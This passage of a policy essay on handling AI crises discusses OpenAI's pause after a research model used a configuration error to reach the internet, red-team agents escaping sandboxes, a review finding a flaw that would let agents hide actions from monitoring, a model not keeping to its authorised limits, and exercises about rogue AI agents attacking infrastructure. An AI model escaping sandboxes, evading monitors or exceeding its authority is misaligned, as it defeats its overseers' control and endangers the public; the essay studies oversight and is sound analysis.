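In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The 30-minute rule required staff to pause the activity concerned. OpenAI went much further and stopped training and internal use of its most advanced models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. No published rule required such a broad pause, so most of it seems to have been discretionary.

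OpenAI handled the restart better than it had in July. Before it resumed training, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of the repaired systems. The agents found unknown flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. OpenAI says that none of the escape routes was both easy for agents to use and hidden from its monitoring, which does not rule out easy routes that it could detect or hidden ones that were difficult to use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes moving the company's training and testing into offline environments.

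The day before, METR and Redwood had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs. Although the reviewers couldn't order OpenAI to do anything, they found problems that its own staff had missed or left open. This supports the narrower claim that outsiders help when they can gather their own evidence.

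OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that in internal tests the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says more generally that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

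This decision was based on an existing standard. Since August, OpenAI had required stronger evidence that its models behave as intended, but it had not attached a figure to that requirement. If OpenAI had announced in August how often a model may overstep its limits in a named test, outsiders could have checked whether GPT-6.1 Astra passed or failed. Developers might train models to do well on that test alone, but a fixed figure would be harder to reinterpret just before a profitable launch.

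Posner could fairly claim the September pause and the shelved release as successes for discretion. OpenAI's leaders gave up time and revenue although, on the published record, no rule or outside body forced them to. They may have acted partly to protect their reputation, since the July attack had been widely reported and another would have been worse. But they had the same discretion in June, before the attack. A company that stops after a public scandal may not stop before one, and it can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

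### Who could have enforced a pause

OpenAI's internal safety group can only advise. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt a release, an authority recognised in OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee is still an internal check in this debate's terms, although it doesn't answer to the managers who want to launch the product. Its authority also wouldn't have helped much in July, when no release was under way. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document designed to meet Californian and European legal requirements, involves governments, but the company's voluntary pauses don't depend on it.

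By early December OpenAI was proposing that all developers be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each new threshold of ability, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. At the first threshold, they would have to show that they can monitor a system's behaviour well enough. OpenAI wants shared rules so that careful companies don't end up at a commercial disadvantage, and it cites its own September pause as an example of how caution can set a company back. Anthropic gave the same problem as its reason for dropping its pledge.

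Shared thresholds would resolve the objection about rivals only if someone other than the companies decided when a model had crossed one. Elster's suspicion that people in politics mostly want to bind others would also apply. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and has published figures for its own models. That may be a sensible place to start, but a leading developer that helps choose the measure could, even without meaning to, favour limits that constrain its competitors more than itself. Perplexity is also of little use for predicting whether a model will stay in its sandbox.

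## Whether rules and checks can keep pace with an AI crisis

An AI crisis would include both fast and slow decisions. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about three days and ended before the public heard of it, which was too fast for any legislature to debate the response. If AI agents ever attack a country's power or water supply, they may work faster still. The competence claim seems weaker for such fast decisions, because the best evidence for outside review comes from slower ones, such as how long to hold a prisoner.

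### Four phases

| Phase | Time available | What seems to fit best |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Months or years | Second-order rules about who may order what, plus drills and outside audits |
| Detection | Minutes to days | A first-order rule for raising the alarm, then a second look |
| First containment | Minutes to hours | A rehearsed presumption in favour of stopping |
| Choices about lasting measures | Usually weeks or longer | Second-order rules, with outside reviewers who can refuse |

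Before a crisis, nobody can use urgency as an excuse to skip checks. Officials can decide who may order a data centre disconnected and test whether the order would work. They can also require limits on what AI agents can access, which help even if nobody notices that something has gone wrong.

In the detection phase, people who rely on their own judgement can easily explain a warning away, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June. A first-order rule can require them to pass certain warnings on, but someone still has to look at the evidence to work out what a warning means.

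Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, summarises a CNN report of a near miss, based on four sources. In the spring of 2026, during the conflict between the United States and Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the story is accurate, one person's second look prevented a serious confrontation, and there was evidently time for it. But the senior analyst was an internal check, so the case offers little support for involving Congress or a court.

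For first containment, a presumption seems better than either a strict rule or complete discretion. Under this presumption, staff would stop the suspect system unless they had good evidence that stopping it would be worse. The numerical model of rule-following suggested that exceptions are worth allowing if people can tell fairly well when a rule doesn't fit, and engineers who know the system may be able to do that. Staff will also need discretion over decisions the rule doesn't cover, such as which of several infected networks to disconnect first.

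Lasting measures include banning a type of model, taking control of a company's computers or retaliating against a foreign government. Whether a measure can be undone matters more than when officials consider it. A president might want to order a missile strike within an hour of a cyberattack, but the case for a second opinion would still be strong because the strike could not be undone.

### What an hour of delay costs

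Suppose, for illustration, that the harm from an incident doubles every six hours, so that after *t* hours it has multiplied by 2^(*t*/6). The harm would grow by about 12% during a one-hour check. During a three-day procedure it would double twelve times, reaching 4,096 times its original level. With these numbers, lack of time is a strong reason to skip the three-day procedure but a weak reason to skip the one-hour check.

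Even a one-hour check can take too long. If harm doubles every ten minutes, it grows 64-fold during the check. Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, can spread even faster. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) found that the number of machines infected by Slammer at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. No human could have reviewed anything in time, but Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, and installing it in advance could have prevented infections.

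Slammer also shows that doubling doesn't last. Within ten minutes it had infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all, and was running out of targets. After that, an extra hour of delay would have added few infections. Harm can also grow steadily. If an attack has done the same amount of damage every hour for a day, waiting another three days multiplies the total by 4, compared with 4,096 if the damage doubled every six hours. Shutting down agents that have already copied a secret file won't undo the copying.

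Shutting down a system can itself do harm. In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to much of the eastern United States. Its staff had standing authority to stop operations, and they shut down the whole pipeline little more than an hour after finding the ransom note. The decision was defensible, because they didn't know how far the attackers had got. But the pipeline stayed shut for about five days, drivers queued for petrol across the south-east, and investigators later found no evidence that the attackers had reached the systems that run the pipeline.

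A comparison between shutting down immediately and checking the alarm first can include the harm of a needless shutdown. Let the damage done by the time of the alarm be 1, let *S* be the harm of a needless shutdown on the same scale, and let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real. If the delay multiplies the damage by *g*, checking first adds *g* − 1 to the damage when the alarm is real and avoids *S* when it is false. Checking first therefore causes less expected harm if (1 − *p*)*S* is greater than *p*(*g* − 1). The table gives the value of *S* above which this is true, assuming that harm doubles every six hours.

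| Chance that the alarm is real | One-hour check | Three-day procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.014 | 455 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 4,095 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 36,855 |

If the alarm is as likely to be false as real, an hour's check is worthwhile if a needless shutdown would do more than about an eighth of the damage already done. A three-day procedure is worthwhile only if a needless shutdown would do more than 4,000 times that damage. The model assumes that the check always gets the right answer and that a shutdown works at once. Neither will always be true, and a check that is often wrong is worth less than calculated here.

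It is often better to pause the system first and then check. An AI company can usually suspend a test for an hour with little disruption, while cutting a hospital's electricity for that long would be far more disruptive. So the presumption in favour of stopping is strongest for systems that nobody depends on yet, which include most models still in training or testing.

### What officials did in exercises

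No government has yet managed a large AI crisis, so the nearest substitute is a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented emergency. One of the first between the US government and AI companies took place in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), more than 50 experts spent four hours on it, partly to work out how government and industry could share information about threats. The organisers didn't publish the scenario.

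RAND, an American research institute, has published much more about its own exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In each two-hour session, the players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. They learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

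The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as against Taiwan. If the agents were acting on their own, the players wanted China's help to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. They could hardly do both. This is a good reason to check before retaliating, because in the story the true answer became known a week later, and a president who had already moved against China would have lost the partner he needed most.

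The players also suggested measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as hardening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and drones. These measures are well suited to first-order rules, since officials could write and rehearse such rules without knowing the culprit. But players in all four runs doubted that the United States could carry out a large coordinated shutdown. They didn't know which systems to switch off first or what the side effects would be. Giving the president more discretion would not have solved this problem.

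RAND has run similar exercises in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large numbers of cyberattacks, and the players' own government had funded and publicly backed its developer. Then a rival developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards. This model was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it, so pressure on a single developer would no longer control the problem.

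The European players had not agreed beforehand on a threshold for a national crisis, and they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they had to rely on its developer. The officials therefore wanted some things that Holmes would recommend, including agreed triggers and their own source of evidence, but they also found that one kind of consultation, international negotiation, moved too slowly to help.

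These exercises prove very little about what works. Robot Insurgency had 50 players, but 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and one run had only one official among its twelve players. RAND staff wrote the scenarios and then picked out the main themes from notes of the discussions. If nobody in a scenario knows who the attacker is, players will ask for better ways to identify attackers. Players with two hours and no budget limit will also ask for more plans and equipment than they would pay for. The American and European players wanted similar things, which is encouraging, but less so than it seems, because RAND used much the same method for both.

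Adding more exercises and participants doesn't remove these weaknesses. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises with 119 participants about a virus that someone had designed with AI and accidentally released. To find out whether plans help, researchers would have to give some groups a plan and others none. Smith and colleagues propose something similar, in which later players would test prepared playbooks or have a quick way to identify the attacker. Even then, the organisers would decide what happened after each choice, so the exercise could show whether players with a plan decided faster or more consistently, but not whether they would have saved more lives.

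### What governments have fixed in advance

By late 2026 several governments had written rules for AI incidents, but most would apply before or after a crisis rather than during one.

| Arrangement | Main provision | When it could help |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Mostly afterwards |
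| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers report safety incidents within 72 hours | Mostly afterwards |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Mostly afterwards |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate models and restrict or recall them | Before and after, and perhaps during a slow crisis |
| US-China incident channel | Each government can contact the other about AI incidents | During, if somebody answers |

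If harm doubles every six hours, it grows 16-fold by a 24-hour reporting deadline and 4,096-fold by a 72-hour one. A reporting duty can still help the next victim and let officials learn from incidents that a company would rather keep quiet. But California's SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute at length whether the July break-in qualified.

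Audits are slower still. An earlier draft of California's law would have required large developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. Developers must instead disclose the extent to which they involve outside evaluators. An annual audit would be no use during an attack, but it could establish beforehand whether a company's shutdown procedure works and whether its monitoring would detect an escape, without delaying anyone in an emergency.

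The EU has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It can demand documents and evaluate a model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But these powers mostly cover models on the market, and the main model in the July attack was unreleased. A recall also does not remove copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

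The EU may also lack the people to use these powers quickly. *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that the EU has legal authority but no trusted body that can test sensitive models, whereas the United Kingdom built its AI safety institute for that purpose. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, want the EU to monitor attacks by AI agents in real time. Without such capacity, the Commission could have to ask a developer how dangerous its own product is, as the ministers did in the FlowGPT exercise.

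American emergency planning still depends heavily on cooperation. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American computer networks, ran two exercises with companies and foreign governments, listed in its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. In January 2025 the agency published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. The playbook lists whom companies should contact and what they should send, which is useful in the first hours, but it is voluntary and gives nobody the power to shut anything down.

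### A line between Washington and Beijing

The incident channel between the United States and China is the only international arrangement in the table meant for use while an incident is still unfolding. An article in Lawfare describes a scenario in which the two governments might need it. China learns that a leading AI system in a third country is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two governments may have only minutes to act together. A message could also prevent mistaken retaliation by letting one government explain that an attack from its territory was an accident.

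The governments announced the channel in September 2026 in almost the same words, according to the statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but they said little about how it would work. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor, Stephen Wu, asks what would count as an incident and "who sits at each end". When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, but Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media report, gives no details of the channel. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from a Taiwanese news group, reports that the governments set their next AI talks for 27 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first round, and neither would normally be the first to hear about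 a cyberattack.

A channel between the two governments is a very light second-order rule, because it doesn't tell either one what to do or let one veto the other's plans. It could provide evidence that a president's own advisers lack, if the other side tells the truth. A government that attacked deliberately will also say it was an accident, so the channel works best if the two sides have agreed beforehand what evidence to exchange. Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted such a channel to exist before the crisis began.

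Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement after their talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The agreement is hard to count as a precommitment, since neither leader would lose much by changing his mind. Human involvement would not guarantee a check either. In the case of the Chinese ship, several people apparently acted on the chatbot's report before one of them questioned it.

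### Who should decide in the first hours

Posner's arguments have some force in AI crises. AI agents may do things that nobody has described, so a rule written beforehand may forbid the only response that would work. Secrecy also matters in a new way, because agents that can read a published shutdown plan may be able to prepare for it. Expertise is scarce, and the players in Robot Insurgency noted that most of it is inside AI companies. A judge or senator who had to approve each step would need briefings from the people busy handling the emergency.

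These are strong reasons not to require anyone outside the executive to approve initial containment, but they aren't reasons to avoid writing rules beforehand. The same players wanted "rules of engagement" for rogue AI agents precisely because the threat was new and they expected to have little time. Officials can keep the technical details of a shutdown plan secret while publishing who may use it and for how long. The scarcity of expertise affects the president too. If neither the White House nor Congress understands a model, concentrating power in the White House leaves the president dependent on the developer.

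This dependence is probably the best reason for an outside check on AI in particular. A developer knows the most about its model, but it may lose billions if the government restricts the model, and it may be blamed for the accident. In the European exercises, the government also had a reason to believe good news, because acting against FlowGPT meant admitting that ministers had backed the wrong company. An evaluator with separate access to the model and no stake in the company could correct both biases. But the evaluator must be in place before the crisis, because testing a complex model from scratch may take weeks.

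The case for checks is stronger when an alarm may be false and the response cannot be undone. Some players in Robot Insurgency discussed using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, against the rogue agents. Such an attack might be justified as a last resort, but it would also destroy equipment that hospitals and rescuers need. Nobody could reverse it if the agents turned out to have already moved elsewhere. Taking an hour to have a second team check whether the agents are really there would do less harm than a mistaken attack, unless harm is doubling every few minutes.

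In a fast crisis, the competence claim holds up best for preparation and quick internal checks. Outside reviewers can help before the crisis and once somebody wants to make an emergency measure last. In between, the evidence suggests they can do little except supply information that the responders don't have.

### Authority that runs out

A middle position is to let officials act at once under powers the legislature granted earlier, but have those powers lapse unless someone other than those officials renews them. This is Ackerman's idea on a shorter timescale, and some existing laws come close to it.

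Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations without waiting for Parliament if existing law would be too slow or ineffective. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or within seven days of reaching Parliament if both Houses haven't approved them. The Act covers events that threaten serious damage by disrupting supplies of money, food, water, energy or communications, whatever the cause. So it would cover many AI attacks, although Parliament can't have had them in mind when it passed the Act. The Act is a practical answer to Schmitt's view that law couldn't usefully regulate an emergency nobody had foreseen.

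The EU's rules contain a similar provision. The Commission must normally give a developer at least ten working days to respond before it restricts a model. If the matter is too urgent, it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Because this hearing comes after the measure takes effect, it can shorten a mistaken restriction but not prevent it.

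In the United States, the Communications Act lets a president who has proclaimed a war or a threat of war close or take over facilities for wire communication. It is unclear whether this covers a data centre full of AI agents. The power ends no later than six months after the threat does, but the president has a large say in deciding when the threat has ended, so the time limit constrains him much less than a vote in Parliament constrains a British minister.

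Authority granted in advance becomes more dangerous when a signal triggers it automatically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI emergency happens once in ten years, and that a monitoring system catches 99 per cent of emergencies but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary days. The system would produce about 37 false alarms for every real one. That would be tolerable if each alarm only paused a few tests for an hour, but if each one cut off a city's water pumps, people would soon disconnect the system.

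People may also change their behaviour because they know about the trigger. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading for fifteen minutes if a leading index fell by 5 per cent and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7 per cent. It closed the market on two of its first four days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before they lost the chance, and regulators then dropped it. A similar rule on American exchanges, with a first threshold of 7 per cent, stopped trading four times in March 2020 and was kept, which suggests that success depends on how the rule is designed. An attacker who knew what would trigger an AI shutdown could fake the signal and use the government's own defences to cut off the power. A foreign government might also mistake a sudden shutdown of military networks for preparation for war, a risk that the channel with China could also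 help reduce.

People who write an automatic rule should therefore also write a procedure for reversing it. In January 2018 an official in Hawaii mistakenly sent the public a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The state took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because it had no plan for a false alert.

Emergency powers with an expiry date could lapse in the middle of a crisis, because an attack that disrupts transport and communications may stop the legislature from meeting to renew them. One remedy is to set separate rules for the government's powers and for the systems it has shut down. The power to seize new data centres could end after a few days without a vote, while a model that had already escaped once stayed off until its developer showed an independent evaluator that it was safe to restart. For a power station or a hospital network, the default should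 probably be the opposite, with service resuming unless officials can justify keeping it off.
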